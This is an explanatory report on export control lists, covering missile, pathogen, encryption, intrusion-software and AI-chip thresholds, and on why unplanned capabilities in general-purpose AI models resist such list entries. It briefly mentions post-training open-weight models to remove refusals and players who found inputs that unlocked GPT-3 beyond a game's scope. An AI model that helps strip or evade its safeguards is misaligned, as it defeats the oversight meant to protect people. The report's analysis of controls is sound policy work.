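# Export control lists and AI models whose dangerous capabilities were not designed in

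## What is an export control list, and how does it describe what it controls?

An export control list is an official list of items that need a government licence to be sent abroad. Each entry describes its item by identity, such as the name of a virus, or by technical specification, such as the range of a rocket or the strength of a steel. Many entries cover dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. An exporter can still send a listed item abroad if officials approve the licence application after considering the item, the buyer and the likely use.

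### The four regimes and the national lists

Many of the entries in American, British and European lists come from four groups of supplier countries, known as regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers reactors, centrifuges and nuclear materials, and keeps a second list of dual-use goods. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) aim the second list at items that "could make a major contribution to" a nuclear explosive, an uninspected fuel cycle or nuclear terrorism. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets and unmanned aircraft, and their parts, materials and software. The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for making them into weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the US Commerce Department's export control office, lists 42 countries and the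 European Union as its members. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods, including computers and electronics. The entries for computers and electronics use speed and similar measures.

The regimes are not treaties. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the MTCR's guidelines as an informal standard set by a selected group of countries. An entry binds an exporter only when a government copies it into national law. Governments still have a duty under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which Jones (2021) cites in *Trading Emerging Technologies*. It obliges every UN member to regulate transfers of goods that non-state actors could use for weapons of mass destruction.

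The entry on maraging steel, a very strong nickel alloy, shows how the copying works. The MTCR revised its entry in March 2024. The European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows the same revision to European entry 1C116, where a carbon content of "very low" became 0.03% by weight or less. The Official Journal of the European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) appeared on 14 November 2025, twenty months after the MTCR's text. The UK Government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) shows which regime an entry came from by printing a code letter beneath it: M for the missile regime, A for the Australia Group, W for Wassenaar, and N or T for the two nuclear lists.

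### Four entries

The best-known entry on any of these lists is probably Item 1.A.1 in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). It covers complete rocket systems that can deliver "at least a 500 kg 'payload' to a 'range' of at least 300 km". Another entry covers unmanned aircraft with the same payload and range.

The maraging steel entry, 6.C.8, sets minimum values for tensile strength, the pull that a material withstands before it breaks. It covers steel that is usable in the listed rockets and has a strength of at least 0.9 gigapascals (GPa) before its final hardening, or "1.5 GPa in the precipitation hardened stage". At 1.5 GPa, a wire with a cross-section of one square millimetre would hold up about 150 kg. The steel must also come in a shape that suits a rocket: sheet, plate or tubing no more than 5 mm thick, or tubing with an inner diameter of at least 270 mm and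 a wall no more than 50 mm thick.

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) sets a size threshold for fermenters, the vessels in which laboratories and factories grow micro-organisms. To be controlled, a fermenter must be able to grow micro-organisms, or live cells for making viruses or toxins, without releasing aerosols, and have "a total internal volume of 20 litres or greater". Smaller fermenters appear only in guidelines for raising awareness in industry, which single out bulk orders and designs that link several vessels together.

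The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) identifies pathogens by name, without numerical criteria. It includes variola virus (smallpox), *Bacillus anthracis* (anthrax), *Yersinia pestis* (plague) and several dozen more. The listing applies to isolated live cultures, whether natural, modified or built from scratch in a laboratory, and exempts licensed vaccines.

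### Working through the missile entry

Suppose a foreign university wants to buy a sounding rocket, which carries scientific instruments up through the atmosphere and lets them fall back. The manufacturer's brochure lists a capacity of 420 kg of instruments and a landing point 60 km from the launch pad. Both figures look safely small. The exporter would apply the MTCR's definitions in these steps.

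1. Decide what kind of thing it is. The entry puts ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and sounding rockets together, so the scientific purpose makes no difference.
2. Work out the payload. This means all the mass on board that does not serve to keep the rocket flying. For a sounding rocket it takes in the instruments and also recovery gear such as parachutes, if someone could remove that gear without damaging the structure. Say the recovery gear weighs 90 kg. The payload is now 510 kg.
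3. Work out the range. The usual landing point is irrelevant. What counts is the greatest distance over the ground that the rocket could cover with full tanks, on the best possible trajectory, in a standard atmosphere with no wind. A rocket that normally flies almost straight up goes much farther at a flatter angle, and the company's engineers arrive at 340 km. They may not subtract anything for operating restrictions or for the reach of the radio link.
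4. Compare both results with the entry. The rocket passes 500 kg and 300 km, so it falls in Category I, to which, according to the MTCR, member countries apply the greatest restraint.

The company's rocket could still be subject to export controls if its payload were 450 kg. A rocket can usually carry a lighter payload farther or a heavier one a shorter distance, and the annex requires governments to consider this trade-off when they review an application. A separate Category II entry, which gives governments more discretion, also covers complete rockets that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload.

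Whether the university's rocket needs a licence is an engineering question, and two competent engineers with the same drawings should reach the same answer. Officials consider what the university wants the rocket for only when they decide whether to grant the licence.

### What the method takes for granted

This way of writing rules depends on some facts about rockets, steel and fermenters that nobody normally needs to spell out.

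For manufactured items, somebody chose the property that the list describes. A rocket reaches 340 km because engineers sized its tanks and motor, and its maker knows or can calculate the range before building it. Where the MTCR uses the words "usable in" or "capable of", an item can qualify even if nobody configured it for missiles. The annex gives the example of a military-grade memory circuit that would work in a guidance system, but the circuit's maker still wrote its specification. Nobody designed anthrax, so for pathogens the list relies on laboratories knowing which organisms they have.

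The exporter can also measure the property before shipment, using an agreed method. The annex sets the temperature at which maraging steel must be tested (20°C), and the Australia Group names two laser techniques for measuring the droplets from aircraft spray nozzles. A few entries are harder to check. The Australia Group controls a gene from a listed bacterium or fungus if it could "endow or enhance pathogenicity", which a technical note explains as being likely to make an organism more capable of being used to deliberately cause disease or death. An exporter has to predict this effect rather than measure it, but the prediction at least starts from a gene of a named organism.

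The property that a list uses to describe an item stays roughly the same after the sale. A 20-litre vessel, for example, still holds 20 litres. A buyer can make a rocket go farther by flying it at a different angle or ignoring a promise to fly it short, so the missile annex evidently defines range in a way that neither action can change. Under the annex, approval of an export also covers later software that corrects defects, provided that it does not otherwise enhance the item's capability or performance.

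The hardest requirement to meet is that a threshold should track usefulness for weapons. The strength of maraging steel does so fairly well, though the right threshold depends on the weapon. The missile entry starts at 1.5 GPa for hardened steel, while the American nuclear export rules, in the copy at CustomsMobile, specify 1.95 GPa or more for the spinning parts of uranium centrifuges. Volume is a cruder guide, since a vaccine plant and a weapons programme can use the same fermenter. For some equipment the Australia Group sets a maximum as well as a minimum. Its entry on spray dryers covers those that evaporate 0.4 to 400 kg of water an hour, presumably to exclude the large machines used in the food industry. Drafters also revise their thresholds. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) covered gene synthesisers that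 could make more than 1.5 kilobases of continuous DNA or RNA with an error rate below 5%. By October 2025 the length threshold had dropped to 0.5 kilobases and the error-rate condition had been removed.

This link between number and weapon is weaker for general-purpose machines. A 3D printer, for example, can make a toy or a missile part. According to Jones, Wassenaar members agreed to control one narrow type of printing equipment, used for turbine blades, but proposals for broader controls failed in the missile regime in 2014 and in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. He concluded in 2021 that efforts to list new technologies had largely failed where the military use was unclear. The European list of November 2025 has a new entry for additive manufacturing equipment, however, so a technology that is not listed at first may still be listed later. Viski, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial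 Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls*, similarly expected early list-based controls on AI to be ineffective in most situations, especially where the motive was economic competition.

Last, there has to be a transfer. The Australia Group defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the country, which for technical know-how can include a fax or a telephone call. The licence covers that transfer, so if the buyer never receives the item in any form, officials have nothing obvious to license.

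### The legal vocabulary

Control lists cover software and technology as well as physical goods, and they define both terms narrowly. The regimes define *software* as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", where a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out or that can be converted into such a form. *Technology* means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, not the product itself. This information may take the form of blueprints, formulae, manuals or training.

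Two qualifiers, *required* and *specially designed*, limit what a list controls. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines *required* technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". For a controlled machine tool, that would include the method that gives the tool its controlled accuracy, but not the instructions for painting it. *Specially designed* is narrower still in the missile annex. It describes items whose development gave them unique properties for certain predetermined purposes, and a piece of missile equipment qualifies only "if it has no other function or use". American law uses the same phrase with a longer test. The test first covers an item if development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance in a list entry, or if it is a part for a listed item. It then exempts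 parts that meet certain conditions, for example because an equivalent part is used in an unlisted product.

The *public-domain exemption* covers software and technology that someone has made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyrighted material can still qualify. Basic scientific research is also exempt from the controls on technology, and the controls on software exclude mass-market software that anyone can buy at retail and install without much help. The reasoning is that a licence for one copy achieves little when every buyer can get another.

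An item that is not on the list may still need a licence. A *catch-all control* requires one because of the item's end use or end user. Ordinary pumps, for example, may need a licence if they are going to a chemical weapons plant. How much an exporter has to know varies by country. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) gives a fairly strict rule for Flanders and Wallonia, where an exporter needs authorisation once it "has grounds for suspecting" such a use. The US Commerce Department can remove this uncertainty by telling a company in an *is-informed letter* that a named export now needs a licence. The duty begins with the notice, without any change to the list.

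Finally, a *deemed export* happens without anything leaving the country. When a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, American law treats this as an export to that person's country. An engineer may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled process to a foreign colleague in the same office.

### Making and delivering a general-purpose AI model

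A general-purpose model is an AI model that is not trained for a single task. The same model may draft letters, translate, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. Its core is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on many adjustable values, often hundreds of billions, called the model weights. Anyone with the weights, the model's code and suitable computers can run the model.

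Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. The developer feeds the network a vast amount of text, and often images and sound. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been closer. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations they perform is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

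The developer then post-trains the model, which means training it further to change what it can or will do. The developer may reward correct solutions to mathematical problems, show the model examples of helpful answers, or train it to refuse certain requests. This stage has no natural end, because the developer or anyone else who has the weights can post-train the same model again months later.

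Customers use a model in two main ways. In the more guarded one, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the customer sends requests over the internet and receives answers without getting the model itself. The developer can add safeguards, such as refusals, filters and access limits, that keep users from the model's harmful abilities, and can cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People can then copy the model, run it on their own machines and train it further, for instance to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

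An AI developer decides how big a model to build, what data to use and how long to train. An engineer sets a rocket's range in advance, but nobody sets how much an AI model will help someone break into a computer network or grow a pathogen. The developer may discover such abilities only by testing the finished model, or may hear of them from users. A control list entry for dangerous models therefore needs a criterion comparable to the missile entry's 500 kg and 300 km. It must be a property that an exporter can establish before the model is exported and that separates dangerous models from the rest.

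## How have technical thresholds held up for computers, encryption and chips?

Long before anyone proposed a list entry for AI models, governments had written entries for computers, encryption, hacking tools and computer chips. All four have far more civilian uses than military ones, so each entry has to separate dangerous exports from a large ordinary trade in nearly identical goods. The entry for hacking tools describes what the software does, while the others rely mainly on numerical thresholds.

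### Computers

In the 1990s governments rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated the rating by taking each processor's maximum arithmetic speed, adjusting it for the length of the numbers involved, and combining the results for all the processors. The rating depended only on the design, so a manufacturer knew it before selling the computer.

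Officials wanted to limit exports of fast computers because they help in simulating nuclear explosions, designing missiles and breaking codes. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into tiers, with China, Russia, India, Israel and several dozen others in Tier 3. American exporters needed a licence to send a computer to a Tier 3 country if it exceeded 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), or 2,000 MTOPS for a military buyer. Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised the limits five times.

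| Announced | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, and all five increases came in the last thirty months of that period. Without them, the controls would have covered ordinary office equipment. In 1999, Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as fast enough to fall under the export rules for supercomputers.

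The US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective. Its main objection was that a buyer could link many small computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did the work of a supercomputer, and the MTOPS rating of a single machine did not account for this. In 2002 the same office criticised the increase to 190,000 MTOPS because the administration had not properly analysed the military uses of the faster machines. Officials had evidently been following the market and neglecting the weapons concerns behind the limit.

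In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with *Adjusted Peak Performance*, which the Wassenaar members had also adopted. It counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind that scientific simulations need, and gives the result in weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion such calculations a second). Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of purpose-built supercomputers, get a weight of 0.9, and all other processors get 0.3. A machine with no vector processors and a peak of 100 teraflops therefore scores 30.

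The weights were a sensible way to be stricter with specialised machines than with commodity ones, but the limit still went out of date. It was first set at 0.75 weighted teraflops. By October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised its computer entries, the limit was being raised from 29 to 70, more than ninety times the original. A buyer could also build a cluster from machines that were each below the limit.

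### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For a well-designed method, the length of the key in bits determines how long it takes to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Key length is a nearly perfect technical parameter because the designer chooses it, anyone can check it, and it directly measures how hard the product's encryption will be for an intelligence agency to break.

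Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption as a munition. From 1992 companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, so they made two editions. Netscape, for example, sold a browser with 128-bit encryption at home and a 40-bit version abroad. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by the foreign version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

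At the end of 1996 the government moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop ways for officials to recover keys. This limit did not last either. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. By the end of that year the government had dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, and the Wassenaar members had agreed on limits of 56 bits in general and 64 bits for mass-market products. In January 2000 the United States began allowing exports of retail encryption of any key length after a technical review. The Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit that December.

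Faster computers were only part of the reason. Strong encryption was also available abroad. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Programmers can lengthen a key with almost no effort, so foreign firms could easily match American products. Banks and online shops also needed encryption that criminals could not break. Any product weak enough for the American government to read would soon be weak enough for others to read, whatever key length was chosen.

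Some of the weakened products stayed in use for many years after the policy ended. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which forced web browsers and servers to fall back on the short "export-grade" keys of the 1990s. Many servers still supported these keys, although nobody had needed them for export since 2000. The Wassenaar list still includes the 56-bit threshold, but it exempts mass-market products and much else.

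### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to control commercial spyware. Researchers had found governments using products from firms such as FinFisher and Hacking Team against journalists and dissidents. Spyware has no equivalent of range or key length, and a short program may do more harm than a long one, so the drafters described what spyware does.

They defined *intrusion software* as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The entry controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control intrusion software itself, because anyone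 whose computer was infected might then have become an exporter.

Security researchers objected that this definition covered their own work. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser, for example, usually has to prove that it matters, and does so by writing a short program that gets past the browser's protections and makes it run the researcher's own instructions. That program fits both parts of the definition. The researcher then explains the method to the browser's maker so that the flaw can be fixed. If the maker is in another country, that explanation could be an export of controlled technology, and a conversation with a foreign colleague could be a deemed export. Companies that test their clients' defences by attacking them had the same problem with their tools.

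The objections became urgent in May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to put the entry into American law. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. The bureau shelved its proposal, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entry.

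In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and software that only delivers authorised updates. They also narrowed the wording from operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The United States' revised rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original list entry.

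The entry had some use in the meantime. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and a numerical limit probably could not have covered the company. But an attacker and a defender may use identical code, differing in whether they have permission and what they want to achieve. The amendments deal with this by making control depend on purpose, which technical entries normally leave to the licensing officer to judge.

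### AI chips

The first American controls on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it reached 4,800 on a measure of computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made sense because the chips that train a large model constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training such models, scored 4,992 and had a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

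Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. Neither chip needed a licence, because the rule covered only chips that reached the thresholds for both transfer rate and computing power. Both kept their full computing power for AI work. The bureau conceded in October 2023 that some chips outside its first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

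The first rule was also hard to apply. Exporters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the word "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry and that they could calculate the score in several ways. The bureau agreed. Its October 2023 rule therefore dropped the transfer rate from the entry and defined the computing measure, now named *total processing performance* (TPP), more carefully:

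TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can theoretically do each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

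For an H100, Nvidia's specifications give about 989 teraflops for 16-bit numbers. This figure already counts each multiply-accumulate step twice, so it is equal to 2 × MacTOPS, and the exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia also advertises a figure about twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data. The rule excludes that figure by specifying "dense" calculations, in which the chip skips nothing. Using 8-bit numbers would not change the score, since the H100 does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

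The bureau added a second measure, *performance density*, to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. It is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal pieces and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is below 4,800. But the density would still be about 19, so each piece would need a licence under the rules in the table. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten pieces to get below the lowest TPP in the entry, and a chip that small would be a poor choice for training.

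| Treatment of data-centre chips, October 2023 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to the bureau for China | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Advance notice to the bureau for China | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its 148 teraflops at 16 bits give a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 line, and a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. It was much weaker than the H100 for training, but its memory could deliver about 4.0 terabytes of data a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. A chip running a finished model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore good at running AI models, a strength that the bureau's measures did not capture. In April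 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip with similar memory or interconnect speed, needed a licence for export to China. In July it said that it would grant the licences.

Gaming graphics cards raised another problem because they get faster every year and would eventually exceed any fixed threshold. The October 2023 rule exempts chips below 4,800 TPP if their makers do not design or market them for data centres. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for China that scored about 4,700.

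The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rules again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). In January 2025, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for the companies that manufacture and package chips for others.

A year later the government partly reversed course. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but ended the presumption that officials would refuse exports to China of chips like Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may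 not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples to confirm the specifications.

Here the officials seem to have set the threshold to fit existing products. The rule names AMD's MI325X as a qualifying chip, and the chip's 1,307 teraflops at 16 bits give it a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia or AMD could not qualify by designing a new chip to score 20,999, because the policy covers only products already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

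### From chips to data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent access to them abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s, partly because data centres there sold computing power to China. Because the chips never went to China, a rule about shipping them there did not obviously apply.

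The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which also removed the American list entry for model weights, is meant to close this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to prevent companies from evading the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (National Law Review, 2026).

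Aggregate TPP is simply the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. With H100s, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the same limit.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". The law firm says the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a low-volume order without a licence. But 760 H100s are still enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours to train, not counting earlier research and experiments. At that rate, 760 chips would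 need about 3,700 hours, or five months. A company could repeat the run without exceeding the threshold, because the rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, not in total.

The rule does cover the clusters that made the MTOPS limit ineffective. It adds up the computing power within a data centre and across linked ones, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether officials would count their sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Operators will presumably try next to stay just under the threshold by keeping sites separate. Splitting a training run between unconnected sites would be very awkward, but a company could easily answer its users' requests from several of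 them.

A data centre's use can also change after the chips arrive. Under the new rule, an operator that starts to provide Chinese companies with computing power above the limit must then get permission, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, so even this numerical rule depends partly on what the customer is doing.

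The legal basis is less secure than the arithmetic. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill, still not law, to give it authority over remote access. The bureau now claims that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China already covered some of these rentals. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between approved companies.

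### Is it enough to update the threshold often?

The four cases only partly support the view that most of these problems come from slow revision, and that a technical threshold works well enough if officials keep updating it. The Bureau of Industry and Security took roughly this view in 2023, when it promised to keep reviewing control parameters that "over time may need to be reevaluated".

Raising the computer limits five times in thirty months kept ordinary computers out of the licensing system as technology advanced, which surely left exporters better off. But each increase also made faster machines available for military use, and none addressed clusters. To choose between limits of 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS, officials needed to know what a weapons designer could do with each, and the auditors found that officials had not worked this out.

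Raising the key-length limits regularly could not have saved them for long. The government wanted to be able to break the encryption foreigners used, but customers wanted encryption that nobody could break. If the limits had risen every year, the government would have been just able to break the permitted keys, and other people with money and patience would have been able to do so soon afterwards.

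The control on intrusion software had no numerical threshold to adjust. Its wording improved a good deal in 2017, but this took four years because the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus among some forty governments. A national agency acting alone can be faster, but it controls only the exports that its own country's law covers.

AI chips are the best evidence in defence of technical thresholds. The bureau made major changes to its chip controls at least five times between October 2023 and November 2026, and there are signs that the controls had an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. It also helped the bureau that very few companies design such chips, each design takes years, and the makers publish the specifications.

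Even so, the bureau revised what it measured as well as the limits themselves. It dropped transfer rate, added density, later turned to memory bandwidth, and finally began to count whole data centres, each time because it had learned that another property mattered. Nvidia could respond faster than the bureau. The A800, with its transfer rate openly set at 400 gigabytes per second, was public knowledge by November 2022, but the bureau did not publish a rule that covered it until October 2023.

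## In what sense do AI capabilities appear unplanned?

Nvidia plans the speed of its chips, but AI developers often say they did not plan their models' most worrying abilities. "Unplanned" can mean at least four things, and some are much harder to handle with a control list than others.

### Four meanings of "unplanned"

The developer may not have intended the model to have the capability. For example, when a company trains a model to write better software, the model can also get better at breaking into other people's software. This matters a lot for rules that depend on the maker's intent, but an ordinary list entry can cover the capability anyway, just as the Australia Group's list covers anthrax, which nobody designed.

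The developer may also have been unable to predict the ability from smaller models. Companies usually train small versions of a model before they pay for a large one, and sometimes the large model has an ability that none of the small ones showed any sign of. Researchers call this an *emergent capability*. Such capabilities make it risky to base controls on a model's size or amount of training, since officials cannot know which abilities models above or below the limit will have. Officials could still write a control list entry that describes the ability itself, and have the developer test the finished model for it before export.

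The problem is worse if the ability is present at release and nobody has discovered it. A rocket company knows it has to work out range and payload, but a general-purpose model accepts requests on any subject, so its developer can test only for abilities someone has thought of, using methods someone has invented. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) warned that even a finished model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities, including harmful ones. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later researchers were still finding better ways to question it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists several of these methods, such as asking the model to reason in steps or to split a problem into easier ones. Each improved the largest version's answers without any change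 to its weights.

Finally, other people may add the ability after release by training the model further or connecting it to new software. The missile annex can allow for what a buyer might do with a rocket because an engineer can calculate the best trajectory, but there is no such calculation for the most dangerous thing a model might do after any further training.

So a specification written in advance can still work when an ability was unintended or unpredicted, if someone tests the finished model. It fails when an ability is undiscovered, because the exporter has no measurement to compare with the control list entry. It also fails when someone adds an ability after shipment, because the exporter's measurement is then out of date. Both problems are worse with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall it when an unwelcome ability is discovered.

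Building a narrow product on a general model does not necessarily limit what users can do with the model. Ganguli and colleagues describe *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game whose makers had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing. Players soon found inputs that made the game produce text on any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

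Most research on unplanned abilities concerns prediction from smaller models. During training, a developer tracks the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. Loss falls very regularly as models grow. The usual formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, since text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find E and the other constants by fitting the formula to small training runs. A company can use a formula of this kind, called a *scaling law*, to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

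Not every task shows the same regularity. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrated this with published results for adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights gave the right answer less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Every version with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, when guessing would give 25%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

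Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to forecast than a particular day. Loss is an average over a wide variety of text, and three-digit addition is a tiny part of it, so the average can fall smoothly while performance on one task changes abruptly. They suggested that predictable gains in general performance make the investment less risky, so companies keep building models whose behaviour they cannot foresee.

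Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and gave the standard definition, that an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Perhaps their most instructive case is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given a single example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, several times the computation used for GPT-3. PaLM beat chance, so GPT-3's developers had apparently misjudged why their model failed.

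The point at which an ability appeared also varied between models. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above near-zero scores at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, whereas Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23, or five times as much.

### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Many of these tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this scoring creates the jumps. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly, its chance of getting the whole sum right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct string of digits, the larger models appeared to improve gradually, Quanta Magazine reported. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of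 "the programmers' choice of metric".

The effect is clearer in a longer task. Suppose a task has 32 steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability p. If every step must succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability p^32.

| Success rate per step | Average number of successful steps | Chance that all 32 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.8 | 3% |
| 95% | 30.4 | 19% |
| 99% | 31.7 | 72% |

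A model's score would rise by about a tenth between the first row and the last if the test gave credit for each step, but more than twentyfold if it counted only complete successes.

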